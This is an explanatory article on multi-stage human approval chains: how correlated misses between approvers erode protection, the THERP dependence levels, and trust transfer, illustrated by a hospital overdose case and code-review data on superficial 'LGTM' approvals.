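# Deference to earlier approvals in multi-stage human sign-off

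## What a chain of sign-offs is and what each stage is meant to add

A sign-off chain is a series of approvals, all required before an action can go ahead. Organisations use them where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. A hospital may have two nurses check a potent drug before a patient receives it, and a nuclear site may have two operators confirm that hazardous material is safe to move. Each approval is a stage, with its own approver and its own question to answer. The proposer is the person or system that submits the action for approval.

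An approver can make two kinds of error. A miss is approving something with a fault the approver should have caught, and a false rejection is refusing something that has no fault. Guarding against one makes the other more likely, since an approver who refuses anything that looks odd will miss very little but also hold up a good deal of sound work.

Suppose a software company requires three approvals before any code change reaches customers. A programmer (the proposer) has rewritten part of the login page. The team lead reads the code and checks whether it works as the programmer intended. The security reviewer checks whether it gives an attacker a way in. The release manager checks whether this is a safe time to ship the change and whether the company can undo it if something breaks. Any of the three can refuse, which sends the change back to the programmer.

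### The arithmetic behind the chain

The case for several approvals is that their miss rates multiply if the misses are independent, meaning that one stage's miss does not make the next stage's miss more likely. Suppose that all three approvers look for the same faults and that each independently misses 10% of them. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, the team lead lets 100 through, the security reviewer lets through 10 of those, and the release manager lets through one. Adding stages is attractive because a company can hire three people who each catch 90% of faults far more easily than it can find one person who catches 99.9%.

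The same multiplication also makes sound changes less likely to pass. If each approver wrongly rejects 5% of them, a sound change passes all three stages with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.86. About one sound change in seven is therefore rejected, compared with one in twenty under a single approver.

In *Human fallibility and economic organization*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) set out this trade-off in general form. They compared a hierarchy, in which two levels must both approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which either of two units can approve it. If one unit accepts a given project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The p² figure holds only if the two levels err independently. If p is 0.1 for a bad project and 0.95 for a good one, the hierarchy accepts 1% of the bad projects and about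 90% of the good ones, while the polyarchy accepts 19% of the bad and nearly all of the good. Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much a bad project loses compared with what a good one earns. An organization that uses a sign-off chain is in effect assuming that approving a bad project does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

### Swiss cheese and bow-ties

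In a well-known model, the psychologist James Reason described the defences of a hazardous system as slices of Swiss cheese standing one behind another (Reason (2000), in *Human error*). Each slice is a safeguard, and each hole is a weakness in it. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's agency for healthcare quality, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The slices include the convention for marking left and right on a scan, the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a check of the records and the mark in the operating room. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice covers it. But in Reason's account the holes keep opening, closing and moving, so holes in many slices can line up at any moment and let harm through. Some holes come from slips and rule-breaking by the people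 doing the work. Others come from what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing or an unworkable procedure, which may lie dormant for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model to a pub in 1987, where the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee later contributed the comparison to cheese. Critics have called the model simplistic, a criticism that Larouzee and Le Coze think is overdone.

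A bow-tie diagram shows much the same idea more strictly. It comes from process safety, the field that deals with major accidents at chemical plants and oil installations. The knot of the bow-tie is the "top event", the moment when people lose control of a hazard, as when a fuel tank overflows. Lines run from threats on the left to the top event, and from there to its consequences on the right. Barriers across the lines on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. The standard guide is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), produced by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American engineering body, with the Energy Institute in London. In its glossary, CCPS defines a barrier as something that can do its job on its own, and requires it to be effective, independent and auditable. For the login page, the top event would be a faulty change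 reaching customers. The three approvals would be barriers on the left, and the company's ability to undo the change would be one on the right.

The rule about what counts as a barrier matters because people tend to count barriers, and a long count gives managers a false sense of security, as Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) warn in *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a conference paper on the guide. They reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 supposed barriers before the top event and 32 after it. Applying the rule typically leaves between one and five on each line from a threat. Training and audits, for example, are excluded because they make barriers work better but don't stop anything themselves.

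Both pictures depend on barriers that fail separately. If the holes in two slices always sit in the same place, the second slice adds no protection. In an example about excess pressure in a process system, Johnson and colleagues count the control system and the alarm as two barriers only if they have separate instruments, because one bad reading from a shared instrument could disable both.

Approvers can also share a source of error, which is called a common cause. If the team lead and the security reviewer both rely on the programmer's written summary of the login change, and the summary leaves out something important, they may miss the same fault even if neither knows what the other decided. Reason gave grounds for expecting common causes when he observed that mishaps fall into patterns and that the same circumstances can provoke similar errors in different people. *Barrier Diagram (bow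 tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*, a paper for an American chemical engineering conference, adds that many bow-ties break the independence requirement, and that a common management or safety culture can link barriers that engineers normally treat as independent. The figure of one in a thousand is therefore a best case, which assumes that nothing connects the three approvers' misses. A real chain does worse, and how much worse depends on how strongly the misses are correlated.

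### Together, in parallel and in sequence

Whether checks can fail separately depends heavily on how people carry them out, which everyday terms often don't make clear. In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) collected the terms that hazardous industries use for checks by people. They found that "double-checking" can refer to someone reviewing their own work, two colleagues reviewing it together, or a colleague reviewing it independently. A rule that requires a double check may therefore produce quite different behaviour on different sites.

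When two people do one check together, they look at the same screen or the same valve at the same time and agree on what they see. The nuclear industry's name for a common form of this is peer-checking. It has a real use, because a colleague who is less absorbed in the task may notice that the performer is about to act on the wrong component. It gives the organisation one agreed verdict, however, and not two separate ones. If the programmer calls the team lead and the security reviewer into a meeting and talks them through the login change, the company ends up with two signatures and something closer to a single check. Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article from a British consultancy, passes on a story about a step that kept going wrong until it had seven checks. All seven took place together, and each person probably presumed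 that somebody else in the group was checking properly. (The writer cheerfully admits that the number may have grown in the telling.)

Two people who check in parallel have no contact until both have finished. In the software company, the team lead and the security reviewer would receive the code on the same morning and separately send their verdicts to someone else, who would compare them. Each would be making a blind check, which is one made without knowledge of any earlier verdict. Independence requires more than avoiding contact. Watson and Sides recommend separating the two people in time and distance and also giving them different sources of information, so that nothing the first person wrote or calculated shapes what the other sees. Parallel checking takes more labour because both people must examine every item, including those the other would refuse.

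In most sign-off chains, people decide in sequence, such as the team lead, then the security reviewer, then the release manager. Later approvers may or may not know what earlier ones decided. If the team lead's verdict appears on the security reviewer's screen, it is a visible approval, which means an earlier verdict that a later approver knows before deciding. If the team lead also adds a note saying that the login code looks fine and only the error messages need attention, the security review becomes a primed check, in which the first checker passes on information that may influence the second. Human Reliability gives a hospital example in which a nurse asks a colleague to confirm that a syringe holds 5 mg of morphine, which tells the colleague what answer to expect.

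In practice, one arrangement easily turns into another. Watson and Sides describe two pairs of operators who must confirm that hazardous material is safe to move. Both pairs depart from the written method. In one, each operator does the whole check alone, at a different time, while in the other, one operator does the check and the colleague watches. Both pairs could sign the same form afterwards, and a manager who reads only the form could not tell which pair made the more reliable check.

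### Repeated questions and new ones

Stages also differ in whether they repeat an earlier check or add a new one. Under the Chromium web browser project's *Code Reviews*, two committers (established contributors) must approve a change from anyone who isn't a committer, and both review the same code. Other stages check something new. The book *Software Engineering at Google* lists three aspects of a change that need approval, though by default only one reviewer has to mark the change as looking good. Graphite's *How Google does code review* names the three approvals: one for whether the logic holds up, one from the owner of the code being changed, and one for readability.

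The multiplication above applies only where stages look for the same fault. The login change passes three approvers, but normally only the security reviewer is looking for security holes. The team lead might notice a few, and the release manager hardly any. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the team lead misses 70% of security holes, the security reviewer 10% and the release manager 95%. Even if their misses are fully independent, the chain lets through 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 of the holes, or about one in fifteen. The security reviewer alone would let through one in ten, so the other two approvals add very little protection against this kind of fault.

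Stages that check for something new are still useful because they widen the range of faults that reviewers look for, while repeated checks make it less likely that a particular fault is missed. Problems arise when people treat three signatures for different checks as three checks of the same thing. A release manager who only confirms that the other two have signed is an extreme case. Process engineers expect an active barrier to detect a problem, decide what to do and act on the decision, so Johnson and colleagues don't count a shutdown valve as a barrier without its sensor and control logic. A release manager who looks only at signatures likewise cannot detect faults in the code.

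The remedy at this level is mostly to tell people what their stage is for. Watson and Sides argue that a checker must understand the particular failure the check guards against, including, for instance, whether they are checking that someone finished a task or that they finished it correctly. Chromium instructs programmers who pick several reviewers to state what each should do. Otherwise, according to its guidance, reviewers may assume that nobody needs their input or waste time on redundant reviews.

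### What reaches the later approvers

In a sequence where a refusal stops the process, later approvers receive only items that everyone before them has approved. The security reviewer sees only changes that the team lead has passed, and the release manager sees only changes that both colleagues have passed. Even if the company removed every name and verdict from the release manager's screen, the release manager would still know how the others had decided, because a refused change would not have arrived. A blind check at a late stage therefore requires a further measure, such as sending on some of the refused changes or keeping approvers from knowing where they stand in the order.

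Filtering also reduces the share of faulty changes that later approvers see. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, and the three approvers again ask the same question, miss 10% of faults independently and wrongly refuse 5% of sound changes. One in ten of the changes the team lead reviews is faulty. The security reviewer receives 865 changes, of which 10 (about one in 87) are faulty. The release manager receives about 813, of which one is faulty. At ten changes a week, the release manager would wait about a year and a half, on average, for a faulty change to arrive. In that time, the company would have almost no way to tell a release manager who misses one fault in ten from one who approves everything.

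## How much protection is lost when checkers depend on one another

The release manager will see very few faulty changes only if the two earlier approvers tend to miss different faults. What matters is the conditional miss probability, the chance that the second stage misses a fault given that the first stage missed it. The chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed),

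where the upright bar means "given that". If the misses are independent, the last term is simply the second approver's ordinary miss rate, and 10 of the 1,000 faulty changes get past both the team lead and the security reviewer. If the security reviewer instead misses half of the 100 that the team lead missed, 50 get past them both. Engineers call this kind of link between misses dependence.

An ordinary test of the security reviewer would not show how many of the reviewer's misses the team lead would share. Suppose the company plants 1,000 faults, sends them straight to the reviewer and finds that the reviewer catches 900. The miss rate is 10%, but half of the 100 misses could be faults that the team lead would also miss. To find out, the company would have to test the reviewer on faults that had already got past the team lead.

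### Two sources of dependence

Misses can be linked through a common cause or through knowledge of the earlier verdict. Suppose that the programmer's written summary is misleading for 200 of the 1,000 faulty changes. The team lead and the security reviewer both rely on the summary, and neither knows what the other decided. Each misses half of those 200 changes, at random, and catches all the other faults, so each has a miss rate of 10%. But all 100 of the team lead's misses have misleading summaries, so the reviewer misses 50 of them too.

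Now suppose that the reviewer can see the team lead's approval on screen and therefore passes one change in five without reading it. Of the 100 faults, 20 go through unread and the reviewer misses half of the other 80, so 60 get past. Hiding the approval brings this back down to 50, which is still five times the number under independent checking. To get down to 10, the company would also have to stop the reviewer relying on the summary, perhaps by asking for a review based on the code alone. This assumes that the reviewer would then miss 10% of faults, whatever the summary was like. If the company stopped the reliance on the summary but left the approval visible, 28 faults would get past.

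Human reliability analysts, who estimate how often people make errors in places such as nuclear plants, draw a related distinction. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains how to apply it in SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator. If poor training or high stress affects two tasks, the analyst raises the error probability of each task separately. The analyst then corrects for dependence only to account for any remaining influence, which mostly comes from a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Counting the same influence twice would exaggerate the risk. In the example above, an analyst who knows that a summary is misleading can give each approver a miss rate of one half for that change. No further correction is needed, because the misses are independent within that group of changes.

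### Five levels of dependence

The best-known attempt to quantify dependence is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) presented it in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written at Sandia, an American national laboratory, and first issued as a draft. They treat dependence as a continuum and mark five points along it, each with a formula for the conditional probability of error. In the table, N is an approver's ordinary miss rate. The last two columns apply the formulas to the software company with N = 0.1, conditioning each stage on a miss at the previous one.

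| Level of dependence | Chance of missing what the previous stage missed | Value when N = 0.1 | Share of faults that pass all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0021 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0052 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.030 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The figure for low dependence, for example, is 0.1 × 0.145 × 0.145. Low dependence doubles the number of faults that reach customers, from one in 1,000 to about two. High dependence raises it to 30, and under complete dependence three approvals give the company no more protection than one.

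Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the same form. Each is a weighted average of N and 1, a + (1 − a)N. The weight a is 0 for zero dependence and rises through 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 to 1. This can be pictured as the approver automatically repeating the earlier miss in a share a of cases and checking independently in the rest.

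The conditional miss probability can therefore never fall below a, however good the approver is. Suppose the company trains the security reviewer until the ordinary miss rate drops from 10% to 1%. If misses were independent, the share of the team lead's misses that the reviewer lets through would also drop from 10% to 1%. Under high dependence, it would drop only from 55% to 50.5%. Hiring a better reviewer after the chain fails may therefore be the wrong way to spend money.

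According to Yang and Park, the weights had no documented technical basis, and analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data came in. Yang and Park made a first attempt at estimating the weight from experiments in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant. For each pair of actions, they counted how often a student who failed the earlier one also failed the later one, then allowed for the failures they would expect anyway. Their eight worked examples give weights from about 20% to 100%.

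Those estimates are very rough. Each rests on one or two students who failed both actions, out of 12 to 16 who attempted them. One pair scores 100% because the only student who failed the earlier step also failed the later one. Yang and Park took the ordinary error rate from SPAR-H because they could not measure it in their own data. The students were also carrying out successive steps of one procedure, not checking somebody else's work. The study shows one way to estimate the weights, but it does not support any particular value for a chain of approvers.

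*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) also includes negative dependence, in which an error on one task is followed by success on the next. If the team lead overlooks mainly obscure security holes and the security reviewer is especially good at finding those, the reviewer will miss fewer than 10% of the faults that reach them. A company hopes for this when it picks approvers with different skills, but the five formulas leave it out because none of them can give a value below N.

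### Choosing the level

An analyst using THERP chooses a level of dependence based on how closely two tasks are related in function, how near they are in space and how soon one follows the other. SPAR-H has a table based on whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time, whether they happen in the same place and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and Kelly say analysts may depart from the table if they can justify a different level and record their reasons. They also admit that no detailed guidance on choosing a level was available when they wrote.

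This leaves a lot to judgement. Moving the software company from moderate to high dependence multiplies the faults that get through by almost six, so two analysts who disagree by one level about the same three approvers could reach quite different views of whether the chain is safe.

THERP deals with small steps, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and treats dependence between them as normal, so the analyst has to justify assuming independence. But Whaley and Kelly work with larger events made up of many steps, and they want a compelling reason before the analyst adds any dependence. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a conference paper on the same method, also argues that analysts should not expect to correct for dependence often. The disagreement is partly about the size of the events being analyzed. One approver's entire review looks more like one of the larger events, but two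 reviews of the same code have much more in common than two separate operations in a plant usually do.

SPAR-H has a rule for checkers. If the original error is the first event in a sequence and the first checker's miss is the second, the next checker's dependence must be at least moderate and the one after that at least high. If we count the programmer's mistake as the first event and leave the team lead's miss rate at 10%, the chain lets through at least 0.1 × 0.229 × 0.55 of faults, or about 13 in 1,000. However, Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand over the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator gives a psychological reason for dependence, such as knowing and trusting each other. Even then, an analyst may set it aside for a documented reason. The figure of 13 is therefore better taken as an illustration than as a SPAR-H estimate for code review.

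Their advice to ask why the earlier error happened is perhaps more useful than the rule. A mistaken understanding makes the next error more likely until new information corrects it, whereas a slip by someone who understands the situation does not. Different crews and long gaps in time help only if they bring such information, because a whole organisation can share the same wrong belief. If the team lead missed a hole in the login page by skipping a line, the security reviewer has a fresh chance to find it. If everyone at the company wrongly believes that another system blocks repeated password guesses, a new reviewer may not help much.

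Whaley and Kelly analyse a reactor that lost cooling water while it was shut down. The operators might first fail to recognise the leak, perhaps because they disbelieve their instruments, and might then fail to pump in more water. Whaley and Kelly set the dependence between these two failures at zero, although one would expect a close link. As the water level falls, the pumps start to malfunction and alarms sound, which is enough to make the operators think again. A release manager who receives only the code and two approvals gets no comparable warning.

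Dissatisfaction with fixed levels of dependence has led to models that try to describe how one action affects later ones. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a model in 2021 based on how failure of the first action changes the conditions for later ones. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh similarly object, in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, that predefined levels often lack an explicit account of causes.

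### What another approver costs

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their comparison of organisations to hierarchies with any number of levels. If each level approves a given project with probability p, a hierarchy of n levels accepts it with probability pⁿ, so each added level lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones. The best number of levels is higher when the proposals are worse and lower when evaluating them costs more.

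In the software company example, 100 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, and each approver misses 10% of faulty changes and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If misses are independent, adding the security reviewer to the team lead stops nine more faulty changes and rejects about 43 more sound ones. Adding the release manager stops another 0.9 faulty changes on average and rejects about 41 more sound ones. Leaving aside wages and delay, the third approver is worth having only if a faulty change does at least 45 times as much harm as a sound change does good.

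Under high dependence, the security reviewer stops only 4.5 of the ten faulty changes that arrive. The effect on false rejections depends on the source of the dependence. If it comes from a misleading summary, the reviewer may still reject 43 sound changes. The company then loses between nine and ten sound changes for each fault stopped, up from fewer than five. But if the reviewer copies the team lead's approval half the time, false rejections also fall by half, to about 21. The ratio of sound changes lost to faults stopped then stays the same, but the company pays a full salary for half the reviewing.

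Dependence can also make the last approver look more useful. Under high dependence, 5.5 faulty changes in the batch reach the release manager instead of one, and the release manager stops about 2.5 of them. A company that judges the release manager by faults caught might conclude that the chain is working well, even though the earlier stages are missing the same faults.

Sah and Stiglitz assume that adding a level doesn't change each person's error rates. They defend this by showing that, under certain conditions, members who think strategically about each other's votes would still judge each project by their own evidence. The argument leaves out members who approve everything, on the grounds that an organisation would do better to remove them and adjust its rule, but a real organisation may not notice that it has such a member. Sah and Stiglitz had observed in an earlier paper, *The Architecture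 of Economic Systems* (1986), that an organisation's structure affects both the errors individuals make and how those errors add up. One such effect is social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. An approver who loafs has a higher miss rate in a longer chain, so the calculation for adding a level has to use that higher rate.

### When agreement is evidence

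A completed chain leaves a record in which every approver agreed. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026), a preliminary draft by an economist at Georgetown University, formally models how much one can infer from that agreement about the quality of the first check. In the model, an analyst investigates a question with two possible answers and files a report, and later reviewers may keep or reverse the answer. The organisation wants to reward careful work by the analyst but cannot observe effort directly, so it has to pay according to the final record.

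Two probabilities summarise everything the reviewers do. Preservation, S, is the chance that a correct first report ends as a correct final one. Repair, R, is the chance that a mistaken first report has been corrected by the end. If the first report is correct, the first and last answers agree with probability S. If it is mistaken, they agree only when the mistake survives, and since there are just two possible answers, that happens with probability 1 − R. Agreement is therefore evidence that the first report was correct only if

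S > 1 − R, or equivalently S + R > 1.

If reviewers copy whatever they receive, they agree with every correct report (S = 1) and reject no wrong ones (R = 0). S and R then sum to 1, and agreement is equally likely whether the analyst was right or wrong. Suppose instead that the analyst is right 90% of the time, and reviewers agree with 95% of correct reports (S = 0.95) and reject 60% of wrong ones (R = 0.6). Agreement then raises the probability that the first report was right from 90% to about 96%.

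In a sign-off chain, only approved changes move forward, so the same reasoning applies to changes that the team lead has passed. Here 1 − R is the conditional miss probability for the rest of the chain as a whole. If misses are independent, the two later approvers both pass about 90% of sound changes and 1% of faulty ones, so their signatures multiply the odds that the team lead was right by about 90. If misses are highly dependent, they both pass 30% of faulty changes, and their signatures multiply the odds by only about three.

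Ye then compares paying the analyst a bonus when the final answer turns out to be correct with paying one when the first and last answers agree. If careful work raises the chance that the first report is right by Δ, it raises the chance of a correct final answer by Δ(S − R) and the chance of agreement by Δ(S + R − 1). As long as both are positive, the agreement bonus gives the stronger incentive when R is greater than one half, and the two are equal when R is exactly one half. When reviewers correct most mistakes, the final answer is likely to be right even if the analyst was careless, so a bonus for a correct final answer rewards the analyst for the reviewers' work. A wrong first report is unlikely to earn the agreement bonus, because the reviewers will probably change the answer.

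In Ye's numerical example, a careful analyst is right 65% of the time and a careless one 55%. Each reviewer sees only the previous answer and one piece of private evidence. After one reviewer, R is 0.31, and careful work raises the chance of a correct final answer by 5.7 percentage points and the chance of agreement by 1.8. After three reviewers, R is above one half, and careful work raises the chance of agreement by 3.2 points and the chance of a correct final answer by 2.7. After ten, it raises the chance of a correct final answer by only 0.7 points but the chance of agreement by 4.5.

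The result reverses if the reviewers trust the first report too much. In the same example, once they believe it is right at least 77% of the time, no single piece of private evidence can change their minds, so they all copy the report. This is an information cascade, in which people rationally follow their predecessors and ignore their own information. Agreement then can't be used to measure effort, and the final answer is exactly as good as the analyst's report.

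A company could estimate S and R from past cases in which it eventually learned the truth. Ye finds that a company that can regularly compare the first report with the truth should base the analyst's pay on that comparison, and doesn't need the later verdicts to set pay. The model takes the reviewers' effort as given, and its simple rule about one half requires the two answers to be treated symmetrically. It also assumes that the analyst's effort can affect later verdicts only by making the first report more accurate. Outside the model, an analyst paid for agreement could earn the bonus by persuading the reviewers to agree.

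## Trust transfer: reading an approval as more than the approver checked

The calculations so far assume that everyone knows what each approval covers. In practice, a later approver often sees only a name and the word "approved". Trust transfer means taking confidence in an approver as confidence in the thing approved, without asking what the approver checked. For example, the release manager transfers trust by concluding that the login change is secure just because the team lead's name is on the approval.

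### Trusting someone about something

The phrase "A trusts B" is incomplete because it leaves out what A trusts B to do or to be right about. In *Living in an Impossible World* (2013), the computer scientist Christianson defines "A trusts B about X" to mean that if A believes that B says X, then A believes X. He borrows examples from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who would trust one friend to repay $10 but not $10,000, and another to babysit but not to hold his house key.

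An approval mark usually doesn't show what the approver checked. Suppose the release manager trusts the team lead about whether code works as intended. The team lead's approval is then a good reason to believe that the login page works. It supports "the login page is secure" only if the team lead checked the security of the version about to be released, to the standard the release requires, and did so personally rather than taking someone else's word. If any of these conditions fails, the approval may still be worth something, but less than the release manager thinks.

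### Why trust does not pass along a chain

A release manager who trusts the security reviewer might also conclude that the team lead is trustworthy because the reviewer trusts the lead. This treats trust as transitive, like "taller than". Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that it is not. If it were, one person could add to the things another trusts without the other's consent, and sometimes without their knowledge.

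Christianson's later paper gives an everyday example in which Bob is delighted with the way Carol services his car, so he recommends her garage to Alice. But Carol is attracted to Bob and has been taking special care over his car, and Alice gets worse service. Bob was right to trust Carol and was honest with Alice, but his evidence was only about how Carol treats him.

Christianson also constructs a false proof that trust is transitive, to find where the reasoning fails. Alice trusts Bob about X, Bob trusts Carol about X, and Alice hears Carol say X. Alice reasons that if Bob knew what Carol had said, he would believe X. She considers Bob competent, in the sense that she believes whatever she thinks he believes, so she concludes that X is true. The argument is suspicious because it never uses anything Bob has said, so it would work equally well if he were a liar. The mistake is to assume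 that Bob would understand Carol's words as Alice does.

In the counterexample, Carol keeps a backup of Bob's secret key and is about to lose power while he is offline. She can broadcast the key, so that Bob still has it, or destroy it, so that nobody else can get it. She asks Alice to tell Bob that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows that this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice, who trusts Bob, now has a false belief about the key, although Bob hasn't told her anything.

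An approval can have a meaning that only some of its readers know. The security reviewer may know from experience that when the team lead writes "looks fine" just before a deadline, it means only that the automated tests passed, but the release manager doesn't know this.

Columbia University's *Transitive Trust*, a slide on computer security, gives the opposite view that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C, often unknowingly, and the whole network is only as secure as its weakest link. Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate trust from reliance. Christianson accepts that reliance passes along a chain, and so does the philosopher Alfano in *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*. If the release manager relies on the security reviewer, who relies on an outside tester, the tester's mistake can reach customers even if the release manager has never heard of the tester.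 The slide is right about that exposure, but it gives the release manager no reason to believe that the tester is careful.

### The wrong property

The first condition is that the approver checked the property in question. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a security hole and, as in the invented figures used earlier, the team lead misses 70% of security holes and wrongly refuses 5% of sound changes. The team lead's approval lowers the chance of a hole from 5% to about 3.7%. A release manager who mistakes that approval for a security review with a 10% miss rate would put the chance at about 0.55%, about a seventh of the correct figure.

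A hospital case from 2013 had much worse consequences than a bad estimate. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, said in an interview (UCSF, 2015) that its hospital gave a young patient 39 antibiotic pills when the correct dose was one. The exact number was 38½. Wachter made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

The patient, a 16-year-old with a rare immune condition, was in hospital for a colonoscopy and needed an antibiotic called Septra. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of a chapter from Wachter's book, explains that the hospital required a pharmacist to approve every doctor's order before it went to a nurse. The Doctor Weighs In's *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, like Wachter, traces the error to the electronic order.

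The doctor first ordered 193 mg, calculated from the patient's weight, but the tablets contained 160 mg, so the pharmacist asked her to order 160 mg instead. She typed 160, but the units on the form were milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The patient weighed 38.6 kg, so the order became about 6,200 mg, or 38½ tablets. The computer displayed alerts, and both the doctor and the pharmacist dismissed them. Alerts were common enough to be a nuisance. O'Reilly's chapter preview *The Doctor* reports that even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours triggered one.

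A robot then packed the tablets, and the sealed packets went to a nurse who had been at the hospital for about ten months and was working outside her usual unit. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office, it can have serious consequences* (2016) recounts what she did next. The dose seemed like a lot to her. She thought of asking the head nurse but didn't because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the first barcode, and the screen confirmed that the intended dose was 39 pills. She wondered whether the patient might be part of a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

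The nurse's inference from the barcode scan is the clearest example of trust transfer in the case. Lerner, in *The Robot Will See You Now*, a review of the book, writes that she wrongly assumed the barcode system absolutely prevented incorrect doses. The system correctly compared the pills with the order, but it could not detect that the order itself was wrong. WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that when Wachter asked the nurse what she had been thinking, she said she had thought what a good kid the patient was to take all those pills.

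The robot had also prepared exactly what the order specified. Only the doctor and the pharmacist could have questioned the dose, but a nurse at the end of the process could easily have counted the robot and the barcode as safeguards too. Everyone involved recognised the number but missed the unit. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports Wachter's explanation that they saw what they expected to see.

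The nurse could see 39 pills in front of her, evidence that the doctor and the pharmacist probably lacked. Wachter told AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US healthcare-quality agency, that a worried nurse would once have tapped the doctor on the shoulder, but the doctor may now be typing two floors away. He said in the same interview that he would not go to a hospital without barcoding, so he isn't arguing that hospitals should abandon the technology.

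### An earlier version

An approval applies to the version of an item that the approver saw. In the overdose case, the pharmacist had examined the first order closely enough to ask for a small correction. The new order looked like the one he had requested, but its dose was about 32 times that of the first.

Software teams are supposed to guard against this by reviewing code again when it changes. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) describes the usual process, in which reviewers check each revision of a proposed change until they reach a conclusion. Some tools also cancel an approval automatically when the code changes. But teams don't always follow this process, and code does change after approval.

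*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün, 2024) compared proposed changes that reviewers had commented on with those they had not, using data from five large software projects. Reviewers commonly write "LGTM" ("looks good to me") to approve a change, and an "LGTM smell" is a sign that the review was superficial. The changes without comments tended to include more late commits, which are edits made after the reviewer's approval, and the difference was statistically significant.

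A release manager can learn nothing from a recorded approval about a commit added after it. The late edit may be harmless, such as a corrected spelling mistake, or it could open a new way into the customer database. In *The Merge Is the Signature*, Voss, a software blogger, says that the signature in such cases is attached to something nobody signed off on. A count of late commits can't establish that, because a colleague may have read the edit without recording a second approval.

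### A lower standard

Even an approver who looks for the right fault in the right version may not look hard enough. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) describes senior developers who accepted each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". This is based on its authors' own observations of several companies and doesn't show how common the practice is. In the records, these approvals would look the same as ones that took an afternoon. Voss points out that, in code review generally, one mark can mean that somebody read and understood the change, that somebody opened 400 lines and clicked the button, or that an automatic rule accepted the change and nobody looked.

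Gön and colleagues found that 64.7% of the changes they studied had received no review comments. In a manual check, the silent reviews showed signs of superficiality 3.5 times as often as the others. Graphite's *65% of merged PRs are approved after minimal review* gives a lower share without comments, 46% of accepted changes, based on the code-review company's data on active developers since January 2023. Another 19% had reviews totaling fewer than three words. Of all accepted changes, 8.4% were approved by several reviewers, none of whom left a comment. In a sign-off chain, several silent approvals can look like strong agreement to someone who reads only the record.

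A silent approval can still follow a careful review, since a change as small as one corrected number may need no comment. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference between silent and commented reviews in how often developers reopened the problem reports or requests linked to the changes. If silent reviews let through many more faults, one might expect more of these to be reopened, although a fault can also be reported later as a new problem or never be noticed. The study gives good reason not to assume that every approval represents a thorough check, but it doesn't show that silent approvals lead to worse software.

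The standard for a review also depends on the decision it supports. The team lead might reasonably approve a change to an internal test page after a ten-minute review. If the company later uses the same code on its public login page, the release manager needs more assurance than that review provides.

### Someone else's inspection

Christianson describes a case in which Bob issues a security certificate for Alice's software and relies on Carol to do the testing. Bob's name is on the certificate, but its value depends mainly on Carol. If Bob signs whatever she passes, his signature adds no protection beyond her tests.

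Approvers can also rely on a tool without fully noticing how much of the inspection it has done. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which some reviewers started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus. On average they kept 89% of the issues it had identified, and they mostly concentrated on the parts of the code it had pointed out. Reviewers who started from an idealised automated review, better than the technology of the time could produce, also concentrated on the places it mentioned. Both groups inspected code themselves, but the automated review largely determined which code. If a later approver consults the same tool, the two approvals will have a common cause, because they will share much of the same search.

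Nobody can test everything personally, so relying on a competent specialist is often reasonable, and Christianson's example allows for it. The tests Carol has to run are public, so Alice can repeat them herself or ask somebody she trusts to do so. If Bob says that he relied on Carol's tests, Alice can also ask what Carol tested, in which version and how thoroughly. An approval based on someone else's work becomes misleading when the signature doesn't show that it was, because a later approver then questions the wrong person or counts the same inspection twice.

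### Obedience and over-reliance on machines

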